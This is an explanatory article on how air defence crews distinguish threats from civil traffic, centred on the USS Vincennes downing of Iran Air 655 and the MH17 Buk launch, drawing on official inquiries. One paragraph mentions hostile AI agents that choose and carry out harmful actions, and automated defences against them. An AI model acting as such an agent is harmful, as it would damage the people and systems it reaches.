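# Airliner shootdowns and the problem of telling threats from harmless traffic

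## What must an air defence crew work out before it fires?

Air defence crews have shot down airliners on scheduled flights. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes hit Iran Air 655 with two SM-2 missiles over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines 17 over eastern Ukraine and killed 298. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian unit near Tehran fired two short-range Tor missiles at Ukraine International Airlines 752 and killed 176.

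An air defence system is the radar, computers and weapons that armed forces use to find, track and, if necessary, destroy aircraft and missiles. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of automation in these systems, reports that at least 89 armed forces operate them. Much of the crew's work is discrimination, which means deciding whether a detected object is a threat or harmless. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the official inquiry into the first of the three losses, recorded in detail the information one warship's crew had.

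### From an echo to a track

A radar sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. A single echo gives the distance and direction of whatever reflected it and, on a ship like Vincennes, the height as well. To work out where the object is going, the computer links successive echoes into a track, which is a record of one moving object with a number, position, height and speed. At 06:47 GMT on 3 July 1988, Vincennes's radar detected something 47 nautical miles to the north-north-east, 900 feet above the sea, which seconds later became track 4131.

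Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles and can follow many tracks at once over long distances. Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it was following. When Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the inquiry's findings, he said that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to do so and that people still had to make that judgement. Most surveillance radars have the same limit. The strength of an echo gives some hint of an aircraft's size, but it varies widely with the angle at which the pulse strikes the aircraft.

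The ship's large screens showed each track as a symbol with a line for its speed and direction. An operator could add a label of up to 24 characters. Any aircraft type in that label was a conclusion that somebody in the room had reached and entered.

### What speed, height and heading reveal

So a crew reasons from movement, but movement can be a weak guide because fighters and airliners can fly at similar speeds. Iran had just moved at least one F-14 fighter to Bandar Abbas, the airfield from which Iran Air 655 took off. Iranian F-14s flew at about 250 knots while climbing to their patrol stations, at 350 to 400 on patrol and at 500 to 550 when intercepting another aircraft. An Airbus normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and cruised at 450 to 460. Iran Air 655, tracked as 4131, was flying at 383 knots when the missiles reached it, which is slightly fast for a climbing Airbus and normal for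 an F-14 on patrol.

Speed distinguishes a threat from an airliner only at the extremes. One rule in Vincennes's computers automatically labelled unidentified tracks as assumed enemies if they were above 55,000 feet and moving at 1,150 knots or more, far higher and faster than an Airbus can fly.

Height is also ambiguous, because an airliner climbing to 14,000 feet, as this one was, passes through heights that an attacking aircraft might also choose. A change in height is better evidence, since a dive towards the ship looks like an attack. But Crowe cautioned that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still descend in time to attack.

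Heading alone could not show the crew of Vincennes whether an aircraft was a threat. If an object's bearing, its compass direction from the ship, stays the same while its range shrinks, the object is on course to hit the ship or pass over it. Track 4131 did this, but so would any airliner keeping to its route, because by the end Vincennes was about a mile from the centreline of Amber 59, the civil airway from Bandar Abbas towards Dubai. The crew also could not clear a contact merely because it was in an airway. Eighteen commercial routes covered at least half of the navigable Gulf, and Iraqi warplanes had followed them on their way to attack shipping and on their way home.

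### What a transponder reports

The aircraft can also supply evidence through its transponder, a device that answers a radar query with a code. This query-and-reply system is called identification friend or foe, or IFF, and it works in several modes.

| Mode | Who uses it | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|
| I | Military aircraft | A short code, usually for the kind of mission |
| II | Military aircraft | A four-digit code for the unit or the individual aircraft |
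| III (or III/A) | Civil and military aircraft | A four-digit code that air traffic control assigns |
| C | Civil and military aircraft | The aircraft's height |
| IV | Military aircraft of the United States and its allies | An encrypted answer that requires the current key |

Once a minute, Vincennes's equipment queried every track between five nautical miles away and an outer limit in the first four of these modes. The Navy blacked out that limit in the published report. Iran Air 655 answered in Mode III with 6760, the code the Bandar Abbas tower had given it, from take-off until the missiles struck. An operator on Vincennes believed he had also received a Mode II reply from it, but the airliner could not have sent one, because Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment.

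A correct Mode IV reply almost proves that an aircraft is friendly, since an enemy without the key cannot produce one. In an exercise off the Philippines in May 1988, 17 attacking aircraft were mixed with ordinary traffic near an American air base, and the crew relied mainly on Mode IV to tell them apart. But airliners do not carry Mode IV, so a crew relying on it cannot distinguish an airliner from an enemy bomber, because neither replies.

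A Mode III reply is also weak evidence that an aircraft is harmless. American ships had seen Iranian military aircraft reply in Modes I, II and III, and sometimes follow the commercial routes. Airliners sometimes changed codes while crossing the Gulf.

A missing reply is just as hard to interpret. On 18 April 1988, Iranian F-4 fighters that threatened American ships did not reply in any mode all day. In March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, an American battery of Patriot missiles, a land-based air defence system, got no reply from a British Tornado jet and shot it down, killing both crew. Either the Tornado's transponder or the battery's ability to receive its signal had failed, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. An aircraft that doesn't reply may therefore be an enemy hiding its identity, a friend with faulty equipment, or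 a neutral aircraft that never had the right equipment. Crowe called a Mode II reply "only one piece in the puzzle", and the same is true of a missing reply.

Radio calls have the same weakness. Each American warship in the Gulf had one VHF radio, the kind airliners use, and kept it on the international emergency frequency. The ships could also call on a military emergency frequency, but their crews were briefed on arrival to expect no answer there from Iranian or commercial aircraft. Their standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were calling. Past a certain point, a ship was under orders to lock its fire-control radar on to the contact, a threat that a fighter pilot's warning receiver picks up at once. Airliners normally have no such receiver, and the Navy knew not to expect them to react.

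A crew can also listen for the contact's own radar. Detecting a fighter's radar would have been strong evidence of a threat, but silence was weak evidence that the contact was harmless. Iran held more than 1,000 television-guided Maverick missiles, which an aircraft could launch without turning on its radar.

### Identity, intent and time

The rules of engagement for the captain of Vincennes required positive identification before a ship declared an aircraft hostile and engaged it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. A captain who judged that an aircraft was about to attack therefore did not need to know what it was before firing.

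Other orders made that second route easier to take. Tracks that originated in Iran were first classed as "unknown assumed enemy". A supplement to the rules warned that the most serious danger was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that would appear to behave normally until the last moment. A crew that takes this warning seriously will find little reassurance in a contact's normal behaviour.

The crew has to reason within the decision window, the time between first noticing an object and the last moment when acting still helps. That last moment depends on the weapons of both sides. A Maverick missile could reach 13 nautical miles, and Vincennes's captain wanted to act before the contact came much closer than 10, partly to leave room for more than one shot. An aircraft that appears at 47 miles and closes at about 6 miles a minute takes roughly six minutes to come within 10 miles. Word of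 the contact took time to reach the captain, which left him less than five minutes, and he was fighting a gun battle with small boats throughout.

A crew can fire on something harmless, which is a wrongful engagement, or let a real threat through, which is a miss. More time and evidence make both errors less likely, but once the time to fire is running out, waiting reduces the risk of a wrongful engagement and increases the risk of a miss.

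The year before, the Navy had failed to recognise a real threat in time. On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles into the frigate USS Stark, which never fired back, and 37 sailors died. Revised rules then told American commanders that they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing.

Wrongful engagements have continued, and the victims are often on the same side as the shooter. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18 from the aircraft carrier it was sailing with. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that Navy investigators found the error entirely avoidable. On 4 December 2026 an American F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz after another American aircraft fired on it. *"Incorrect Targeting" Brought Down the F-16 in the Strait of Hormuz* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Pentagon uses the phrase "incorrect targeting" for the incident.

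### Point defence and area defence

How much a crew needs to know about an object also depends on what the crew is defending and how far out. Area defence protects a wide region, which other traffic may be crossing. SM-2, Buk and Patriot missiles are used for this, and they reach far beyond the ship or battery that launches them. Point defence protects one ship or site, as a last resort, from weapons already heading for it.

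The best-known point defence weapon is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on American and allied warships. It was developed in response to the sinking of the Israeli destroyer Eilat, which Egyptian boats hit with Soviet-designed missiles in October 1967. Until then, according to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, fleet air defence had dealt with piloted aircraft.

Phalanx picks up an object at about 10 nautical miles, locks a second radar on to it at about 5 and opens fire at about 2. In automatic mode it does so without an order from the crew. Its software applies three tests:

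- whether the object is getting closer, since Phalanx discards anything outbound;
- whether the object, given its heading and speed, could still turn and hit the ship;
- whether its speed falls between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust.

None of these tests identifies the object, and Phalanx does not use IFF at all. The tests are enough because hardly anything harmless passes all three within two miles of a warship. According to rough figures from the website Military Machine, an anti-ship missile such as the Exocet flies at 500 to 600 miles an hour, 10 to 15 feet above the waves. Airliners never fly like that, and friendly military aircraft seldom do. A fighter is harder to tell from an Airbus, because the two can fly at the same speed and height in the same airway.

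The crew also has no time for anything more elaborate. The curve of the Earth hides an object 12 feet above the sea from an antenna at 50 feet until the object is about 13 nautical miles away. At 600 miles an hour, a missile covers the last 10 nautical miles in a little over a minute and the last 2 in about 14 seconds. Military Machine gives six to eight seconds for the whole engagement, which fits only the final mile or so. Bode and Watts argue that at such speeds, even a system that formally needs a person's approval leaves that person with little more than a brief chance to veto.

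The US Army later made a similar distinction for Patriot. Seventeen years after the Tornado's loss, its manual allowed crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they typically left ballistic missiles to the automatic mode. This distinction works only if the system classifies objects correctly. In 2003 the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew acted on that classification.

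The Phalanx gun has also fired at the wrong targets. On 25 February 1991, during an Iraqi missile attack, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that serves as a decoy. The Phalanx on the nearby frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at the cloud, and four rounds hit Missouri without injuring anyone. In June 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 jet that was towing a practice target, and both crew ejected safely. A review board attributed the shootdown to the gunnery officer, who gave the order to fire too soon while the gun was under manual control.

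People now cite these weapons and their errors in arguments about artificial intelligence. Some hold that defences against hostile AI agents (software in which an AI model chooses and carries out harmful actions) will have to act automatically, as a ship's guns do, because a human would decide too late. The obvious objection, given the shootdowns, is that such defences could mistake harmless traffic for an attack, since computer networks carry a great deal of it, as the sky over the Gulf did in 1988.

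## Why did USS Vincennes take Iran Air 655 for a fighter?

The crew of Vincennes decided within about three minutes of take-off that the contact was an Iranian F-14, but nothing the ship's computers recorded that morning shows one. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Department of Defense's inquiry, sent the computers' data tapes to a Navy laboratory at Dahlgren, Virginia, and compared them with what the crews of Vincennes and two nearby frigates remembered. The tapes and the crew's memories disagree on height, speed and transponder code, and each time the crew remembered a more threatening aircraft than the tapes show.

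### What the crew expected

When Vincennes opened fire on Iranian gunboats at 06:43 GMT, four minutes before the Airbus took off, its crew had reason to think fighters might follow. In the previous American battle with Iran in those waters, on 18 April, F-4s had taken off from Bandar Abbas, and the cruiser USS Wainwright had fired at one that ignored warnings and kept closing. Iran had since moved F-14s to the same airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. An Iranian P-3 patrol plane, which could have passed targeting information to an attacker, was flying about 62 miles to the west.

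Recent experience also gave the crew reason to expect an attacker, so they would have needed less evidence to believe they had found one. In the month before the shootdown, American ships had broadcast 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

The attack on USS Stark the year before had also changed how crews interpreted an unanswered radio call. In September 1987, after the attack, the United States issued a notice telling aircraft over the Gulf to listen on the distress frequencies and be ready to identify themselves, so an aircraft that did not answer now seemed to be breaking a known rule. The political scientist Gene Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, doubts that the details of the Stark attack explain much, since Stark's crew had been unready and unsuspicious and the crew of Vincennes was neither. He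 thinks the Vincennes crew instead carried over the memory of how much harm any serious failure could do.

For the Gulf, Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, had seated his most trusted air defence officer beside him as an adviser. He gave that officer's usual job, coordinating the ship's own air defence, to a less experienced man who had not finished qualifying for it. General George Crist, head of U.S. Central Command, reviewed Fogarty's findings and concluded that this had removed a double check on what junior operators reported. Rogers kept his own display on the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and relied on others to tell him about aircraft.

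### The seven minutes

The heights and speeds in this timeline come from the ship's tapes, as Fogarty published them.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded height (feet) | Recorded speed (knots) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 | – | Radar picks up the contact |
| 06:48 | 44 | 2,500 | 232 | The crew challenges the P-3, which answers and agrees to stay away |
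| 06:49 | 40 | 4,000 | 303 | First warning to the airliner |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | 334 | An operator announces a Mode II reply and a possible F-14; a gun jams |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | 350 | Rogers's adviser tells headquarters that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the contact turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | 360 | Rogers holds his fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | 371 | Last warning on the civil frequency, from the frigate USS Sides |
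| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | 385 | First missile leaves the ship |
| 06:54 | 8 | 13,500 | 383 | First missile hits |

Because one gun had jammed, Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The ship heeled over, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks in the control room. The crew was also talking over an overloaded internal voice circuit and had to switch between two channels to be heard.

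### The transponder replies

Talk of a fighter may have started before there was any evidence of one. Three crew members recalled hearing of an F-14 or F-4 at 06:47, when the contact first appeared.

About three minutes later, the identification supervisor, whose job was to work out what each contact was, read a Mode II reply with the code 1100 on a separate query set at his console and announced it over the internal circuit. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s used that code. Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen, and the crew began addressing their warnings on the military frequency to an "Iranian fighter".

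The ship's automatic equipment, which was also querying the aircraft, never recorded a Mode II reply from it. Fogarty traced the difference to the supervisor's set, which accepted replies only from a band of distances, called a range gate, that the operator had to move by hand. The supervisor selected the contact as it left Bandar Abbas and stayed on it for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved out over the Gulf, but the gate remained over the airfield. The weather that morning was trapping radio waves in a layer close to the sea and carrying them further than usual, an effect called ducting. A military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could therefore have replied to the query, and the set would have shown the reply as if it came from the selected contact.

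This account remains a reconstruction because nobody identified the aircraft that replied, but it explains why the reply appeared only briefly. When a second operator, the tactical information coordinator, queried the contact again after the announcement, he got only Mode III. The label was already on the screen by then, and nobody removed it.

The supervisor and one other operator also remembered the wrong Mode III code, 6675, whereas the tapes show 6760 throughout. Reading the code correctly might not have helped them much, because the Navy had not given its ships a list of the codes that airliners used, and crews depended on notes handed from one ship to the next.

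### The timetable, the airway and the speed

The crew had a list of civil flights, which headquarters had sent to the ships for the first time on 28 June. It showed Iran Air 655 leaving Bandar Abbas at 09:50 on Sundays and Tuesdays, and 3 July was a Sunday. The identification supervisor looked at the list when the contact appeared but did not connect the contact with the flight.

The flight left at 10:17 Iranian time, 27 minutes late. (A second list in the Fogarty report gives the scheduled time as 09:59, a delay of 18 minutes.) In his short history *The Fog of War* (2018), Samuel Cox, director of the Navy's history office, also blames the darkness of the control room and confusion over time zones, since it was 09:47 at the American headquarters in Bahrain. Admiral Crowe later listed the 27-minute delay among the reasons for suspicion, although such delays are ordinary for airlines.

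Rogers also found the airliner's position and altitude suspicious. When the missiles struck, it was well inside its airway, a little over three miles west of the centreline at a point where the airway was 20 miles wide. But the screen in front of Rogers's adviser showed the airway as a single line. Rogers had seen airliners keep very close to the centreline and thought this one was behaving differently. He also thought it was low for an airliner, but the route was only 123 miles long and air traffic control had cleared the flight to climb no higher than 14,000 feet.

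Rogers heard, correctly, that the contact was speeding up, as any aircraft would be just after takeoff. Several of the crew remembered its speed as about 445 knots, some 60 knots faster than the tapes show. His adviser also told him that the aircraft had veered off its route into an attack position, but the tapes show that its course changed by about five degrees in the last four minutes.

These cues were all weak, because an airliner can run late or fly three miles off a centreline on an ordinary day, and an attacker might do the same. But once the crew had labelled the contact a fighter, they read each cue as further evidence that it was one.

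### The unanswered warnings

Rogers gave a good deal of weight to the contact's silence in response to radio warnings. Most of the warnings went out on 243 megahertz, the military distress frequency, which the airliner had no radio to receive. UPI (1988), reporting on an investigation by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, reported seven warnings on that frequency and four on 121.5 megahertz, the civil distress frequency. Fogarty counted five and four. Of the four civil warnings, three came from Vincennes and one from Sides.

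The civil warnings gave the pilots little sign that they were the ones being addressed. The first was to an "unknown aircraft" and gave its course, speed and position in latitude and longitude. The others gave a course, a speed and a height. Only the last, which Sides sent about 40 seconds before Vincennes fired, included the transponder code the pilots had set, 6760. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, a critical account based partly on interviews with both captains, reports that the Navy itself told ICAO this was the only message the crew could not have taken as meant for another aircraft.

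Nobody knows whether the pilots were monitoring 121.5 megahertz, though ICAO's experts noted that the airline required its crews to do so at all times. Fogarty thought the captain probably was not, because he was busy climbing and had to talk to two control centres. The warships were not talking to those centres about this flight, and the centres either did not hear the warnings or did not pass them on.

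Obeying a warning could be dangerous too. On 8 June the frigate USS Halyburton had challenged a British Airways flight landing at Dubai. The pilot turned as the ship directed and came close to colliding with another airliner.

The P-3's answer at 06:48 probably made Flight 655's silence look more suspicious. The P-3 was a military aircraft on the right frequency, and it replied to a message that gave its nationality, type, course and distance. After that exchange, the ship's crew understandably expected the next aircraft to answer too.

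### Why did the crew report a descent?

Rogers heard correct heights for the contact until it was about 15 miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer calling out its range and height, began reporting that it was descending, although the tapes show the airliner climbing throughout. Crowe put the first report of a descent 20 to 30 seconds before the order to fire.

Nobody on Vincennes could see at a glance that the airliner was climbing, because the large screens did not show altitude. To tell, an operator had to select the track, read a number from a small display and compare it with an earlier number from memory. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article on software and military accidents, reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on ships with earlier systems of the same kind, asked for an indicator of rising or falling altitude when his company was designing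 Aegis in the 1970s. His managers turned him down.

Fogarty's main explanation was psychological. After the hearings closed, he brought a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to Bahrain to consider why the testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested "scenario fulfillment". In their account, the Mode II announcement convinced the coordinator that he was watching an F-14, and from then on he misreported what his console showed in an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario".

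Personalities in the control room made this worse. The coordinator thought the new officer in charge of the ship's air defence was weak, and he took much of the lead himself. He told the inquiry that he spoke up at every opening on the circuit because he feared the gunboats were distracting the officers, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. Rogers's adviser did not look at the display in front of him, which would have shown the climb. He explained that he had worked with these people and "had no reason to doubt them".

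Fogarty also offered simpler possibilities. The coordinator may have called out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken the numbers for altitudes. Or he may have mixed up the range and altitude figures on his display. Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner passed through 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

Rogers had a different explanation, which depends on how American ships numbered their contacts. The ships shared radar tracks over a data link called Link 11, and each had its own block of numbers to assign. According to Kristen Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that drew on interviews with Rogers, the mix-up happened in these steps:

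1. Vincennes detected the airliner and numbered it 4474.
2. Sides detected the same aircraft and reported it over the link as 4131.
3. Aegis recognised that the two tracks were one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. No alert told the operators.
4. The destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Gulf, gave 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending towards an aircraft carrier.
5. As the airliner came near 20 miles, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number, instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, and got the A-6, descending at about 450 knots.

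The tapes record part of this. Fogarty's timeline shows that, during 06:52, an operator on Vincennes called up track number 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. The same operator had been following the airliner under that number five minutes earlier. The speed is also suggestive, since 448 knots is very close to the speed the crew remembered and far from any speed the airliner flew.

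Fogarty nevertheless rejected the idea of a mix-up over the link, arguing that no two aircraft had shared the track number 4131. That is a weak rebuttal, because the track number in question is 4474.

A better objection, from the Naval Institute, is that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the contact reached 20 miles, so the A-6 cannot have prompted that first decision. It could still have influenced the final one, a minute and a half later. The timing is also a problem. The coordinator testified that he saw no change in height between 15 and 11 miles, well after the five-second look at the A-6, though other operators remembered a descent between 25 and 20 miles, which fits the timing of that look. The equipment also did not record what Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer called up on their consoles, so it is impossible to tell from the tapes whether one of them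 saw the A-6's figures.

Dotterway compared the figures the crew remembered with the recorded ones and concluded that the reports were based on two aircraft, and that stress mattered less than Fogarty had thought. Cox presents the track-number mix-up as fact. The evidence seems to make it the most likely source of the first mistaken reports, but the mix-up does not explain why the coordinator kept repeating them about a contact that his own display should have shown climbing. Scenario fulfilment may explain the repetition, but it is harder to test than the mix-up because the doctors inferred it from the same mismatch it is supposed to explain. *Machine Failing* notes that later researchers have preferred to blame too much information and clumsy displays.

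Crowe called the misread altitude the most puzzling mistake and acknowledged that the investigation could not reconcile the reports of a descent with the data.

### What USS Sides saw

The frigate Sides was about 18 miles from Vincennes and received much the same picture over Link 11. Its captain, Commander David Carlson, judged the contact harmless. Cox and Rochlin write that he took it for a civilian airliner. But Carlson told the Naval Institute that he had been thinking of it as an F-14, as Vincennes had labeled it, and had decided it was not a threat because it was climbing, slow and sending out no radar signals, and because no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. Fogarty records much the same reasons and adds that the aircraft was not going to pass close to Sides.

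Two of Carlson's sailors correctly identified the contact as a civilian aircraft. They read a code in the 6700s and took it for a flight carrying pilgrims to Mecca. They said they had told their ship's tactical action officer, but he did not remember hearing it, and Carlson learned of it only after Vincennes had fired its missiles.

Carlson was astonished to hear that Vincennes was going to fire, and went through his reasons again. Then he deferred to the more powerful ship, thinking that Rogers "must know something I don't know". The Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes* summarised his 1989 magazine article, in which he regretted not pressing for another look at the transponder code.

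An officer on Vincennes also had doubts. He had noticed the contact slowly rising, and at about 06:51 he jumped up and told Rogers that it was a "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the engagement continued.

Sides was in an easier position because it was not fighting gunboats and the contact was not heading for it. But Carlson did not need to identify the aircraft to judge correctly, because he had an accurate report of whether it was climbing or descending.

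### Admiral Crowe's defence

Crowe argued that none of these mistakes had been critical, because an attacker could copy an airliner's code, route and height. If nobody had said "F-14", the contact would have remained an "unidentified assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In Crowe's view, the critical facts were that an unknown aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle, was flying straight at the ship and did not answer, and that Rogers had very little time.

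Each of his points is sound on its own, but together they apply to any airliner that left Bandar Abbas that morning. If an attacker could imitate every sign of a civil flight, an airliner's crew could show it was harmless only by answering the radio, and most of the warnings went out on a frequency the airliner could not receive.

The other officers in the chain gave the cues more weight. Fogarty called height one of the most useful signs that an aircraft is harmless. He wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. Crist thought that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Rogers's own conduct suggests that evidence could influence his decision. His adviser had wanted to fire when the supposed fighter was 20 miles away, but Rogers waited because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He gave the order soon after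 hearing a report that it was diving.

Crowe had at first relied on the same reports. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared his early public statements with Fogarty's findings. He had said that the aircraft was diving, outside the airway, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and giving electronic signs of being an F-14. The ship was still reporting most of this to headquarters more than nine hours after the shootdown, when nobody was under fire.

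### The critics

Critics mainly fault Rogers for what he did before the airliner appeared. By the Naval Institute's account, he had created the emergency that left him so little time.

That morning an Iranian boat fired a burst near the ship's helicopter. The pilot testified that he had flown to within two or three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. Vincennes then steamed towards the boats at full speed for about half an hour. Shortly before it opened fire, it crossed into Iranian territorial waters, which standing orders forbade. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who approved the gunfire from Bahrain, did not know that it had crossed. The published version of the Fogarty report left out the crossing.

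In his endorsement, Crowe had called Iran's actions the proximate cause of the accident because Iranian boats had started the fight. In 1992 he told a congressional committee that the ship's data showed Vincennes inside Iranian waters, and that the boats had turned towards it at 09:42, Bahrain time. Less had given permission to fire a minute earlier, at 09:41.

Rogers continued to deny that he had entered Iranian waters. He said that he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his missiles, and on another occasion he said that he had lost contact with it beyond 15 miles. The Naval Institute replies that the helicopter could fly three times as fast as the ship and was within range of the missiles all along. Fogarty's findings gave Rogers some support, since crew members on both American ships reported small-arms fire from the boats.

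Rogers's reputation made his account harder to accept. Officers on Sides had nicknamed Vincennes "Robo Cruiser" after an encounter on 2 June, when Rogers closed in on an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship. The captain of Sides at the time had protested, and headquarters had ordered Vincennes to back off.

Aggressiveness explains why the crew had to interpret the Mode II reading and the aircraft's height in the middle of a gun battle, with an airway almost overhead, but not why the reading and the height were wrong. The Navy treated stress as a cause. Rochlin argues that combat is stressful, so a warship whose crew cannot read its instruments in combat has failed as a weapon, however well the instruments work. In his view, the Navy asked whether Rogers had acted properly on the information he had, when it should have asked why the information was so wrong.

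### What the Navy changed, and the settlement

The American command in the Gulf had rewritten its radio warning before the reviews were complete. Fogarty wanted the new wording to include the contact's transponder code, as the message from USS Sides had, but Crist judged the command's version adequate.

Most of the other changes began as recommendations, which the Secretary of Defense approved on 19 August 1988:

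- The Navy should consider showing height on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to say whether a contact was rising or falling.
- It should find a way to make the query set's range gate follow the selected track.
- It should train crews to pick out airliners in a war zone, for instance with target drones flying like airliners and sending civil codes.
- It should study how stress affects crews on ships like Vincennes.

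The last of these led to a lasting research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which the Navy started in 1990.

Fogarty had also wanted to warn Iran that American forces would treat aircraft crossing the Gulf to or from Iran as harmless only above 25,000 feet. Crist rejected this and left the matter to ICAO. Iran Air 655 would not have come near that height on its 123-mile flight.

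Fogarty recommended no punishment for anyone. Crist sent Rogers's adviser a letter of censure for passing on the reports without checking them, and the Secretary withdrew it on Crowe's advice. Rogers kept his command and received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989. The two governments settled in February 1996, before the court ruled. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million to resolve this case and other Iranian claims, including $61.8 million for the families of the 248 Iranians on board. It expressed deep regret but did not accept legal liability.

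## What could the crew that hit Malaysia Airlines 17 see?

Investigators know which missile hit Malaysia Airlines 17, which field the missile came from and which army owned the launcher, but they have no data from the launcher and no testimony from the people inside. They have to infer what the launcher crew saw from how the weapon works, what the aircraft was doing and how people nearby behaved afterwards. After the loss of Iran Air 655, by contrast, investigators could check the memories of the ship's crew against the ship's recordings.

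The flight was flying from Amsterdam to Kuala Lumpur on 17 July 2014. According to *MH17 Crash*, the Dutch Safety Board's summary of the official accident investigation, it was level at 33,000 feet on an authorised route over eastern Ukraine. At 13:20:03 GMT a warhead exploded just above and to the left of the cockpit.

### How a Buk battalion divides the work

Buk is a Soviet-designed missile system carried on tracked vehicles, and its missiles can reach about 80,000 feet. A Russian battalion had a full set of eleven vehicles, according to the Joint Investigation Team (JIT), the international group of police and prosecutors that ran the criminal inquiry (Politie, the Dutch police, *Transcript of press conference JIT MH17 on 8 February 2023*, 2023).

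| Vehicle | Number | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Radar vehicle | 1 | Searches the whole sky and finds aircraft at long range |
| Command vehicle | 1 | Combines the tracks, picks out targets and assigns them to launchers |
| Launcher with its own radar (TELAR) | 6 | Tracks a target, fires and guides the missile |
| Launcher without a radar (TELL) | 3 | Carries extra missiles, which a TELAR has to guide |

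When the whole battalion is operating, a launcher crew does not have to find or identify its target alone. The command vehicle has a wider view and is in contact with higher headquarters, so its crew does most of the work of telling threats from harmless traffic.

A TELAR can also fight alone, using its own radar. Its crew is normally a commander, two operators and a driver. The commander talks to the battalion or the brigade, and only he may launch a missile.

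The photographs and videos from 17 July that the Dutch criminal court relied on show a single TELAR, first on a truck and later driving south from Snizhne under its own power. The court described an escort and guards for it, but no radar vehicle or command vehicle. The crew therefore probably had only their own radar and whatever others told them by radio or telephone.

### What one launcher can learn

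A launcher's radar uses echoes to measure the target's height, speed and course. Air traffic controllers also use secondary radar, which collects transponder replies and can display the aircraft's type, operator and destination.

The controllers at Dnipro, in Ukraine, had that information and were calling the flight by name. At 13:19:49 one of them cleared "Malaysian one seven" to fly direct to its next waypoint, and the pilots acknowledged seven seconds later. The Dutch Public Prosecution Service (2021) estimated in its closing speech at the trial that the missile flew for about 32 seconds. By that estimate, it had been in the air for about 18 seconds when the controller spoke.

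The TELAR can also send a friend-or-foe query, but as with the American Mode IV, a Malaysian airliner and a Ukrainian bomber would both fail to answer correctly.

Flight 17 was flying at about 480 knots and 33,000 feet. The An-26, a propeller-driven transport that Ukraine was flying in the area, cruises at roughly half that speed and cannot climb above about 25,000 feet, so the launcher's speed and height readings should have ruled it out. They could not have ruled out a large military jet such as the Il-76, which can fly at 33,000 feet and not much slower than an airliner. The strength of the radar echo is only a rough guide to size, so it would not have distinguished an Il-76 from an airliner either.

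Looking at the aircraft would hardly have helped either, because it was about 34 kilometres away at launch. At that distance, a Boeing 777, with its wingspan of about 60 metres, looks about a fifth as wide as the full moon.

The crew did choose to fire at this aircraft, but they misidentified it. A Buk missile steers towards the reflection of the launcher's radar beam, so the launcher has to keep the beam on the target while the missile flies. It is therefore very unlikely that the missile was meant for another aircraft and strayed.

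Nobody knows when the crew first noticed the aircraft, so it is unclear how much time they had. When they fired, it was a little over two minutes from passing overhead. Unlike Captain Rogers on Vincennes, they had no report that the aircraft was diving at them. Separatist forces had lost many men to air strikes the day before, so the crew may have feared a bomb. But as far as the evidence shows, the main risk of waiting was losing the chance to shoot.

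### The closed sky below the flight

Ukraine required civil aircraft over the fighting to stay above 26,000 feet from 6 June 2014, and by 14 July it had raised the limit to 32,000 feet. Malaysia Airlines 17 was flying 1,000 feet above that limit.

On 17 July, 160 airliners crossed the area before Ukraine closed the rest of the airspace. The Dutch Safety Board counted 61 operators from 32 countries that sent flights through it from 14 to 17 July. Radar recordings show three other civil aircraft in the vicinity when the missile struck, the nearest 33 kilometres away, and no military aircraft.

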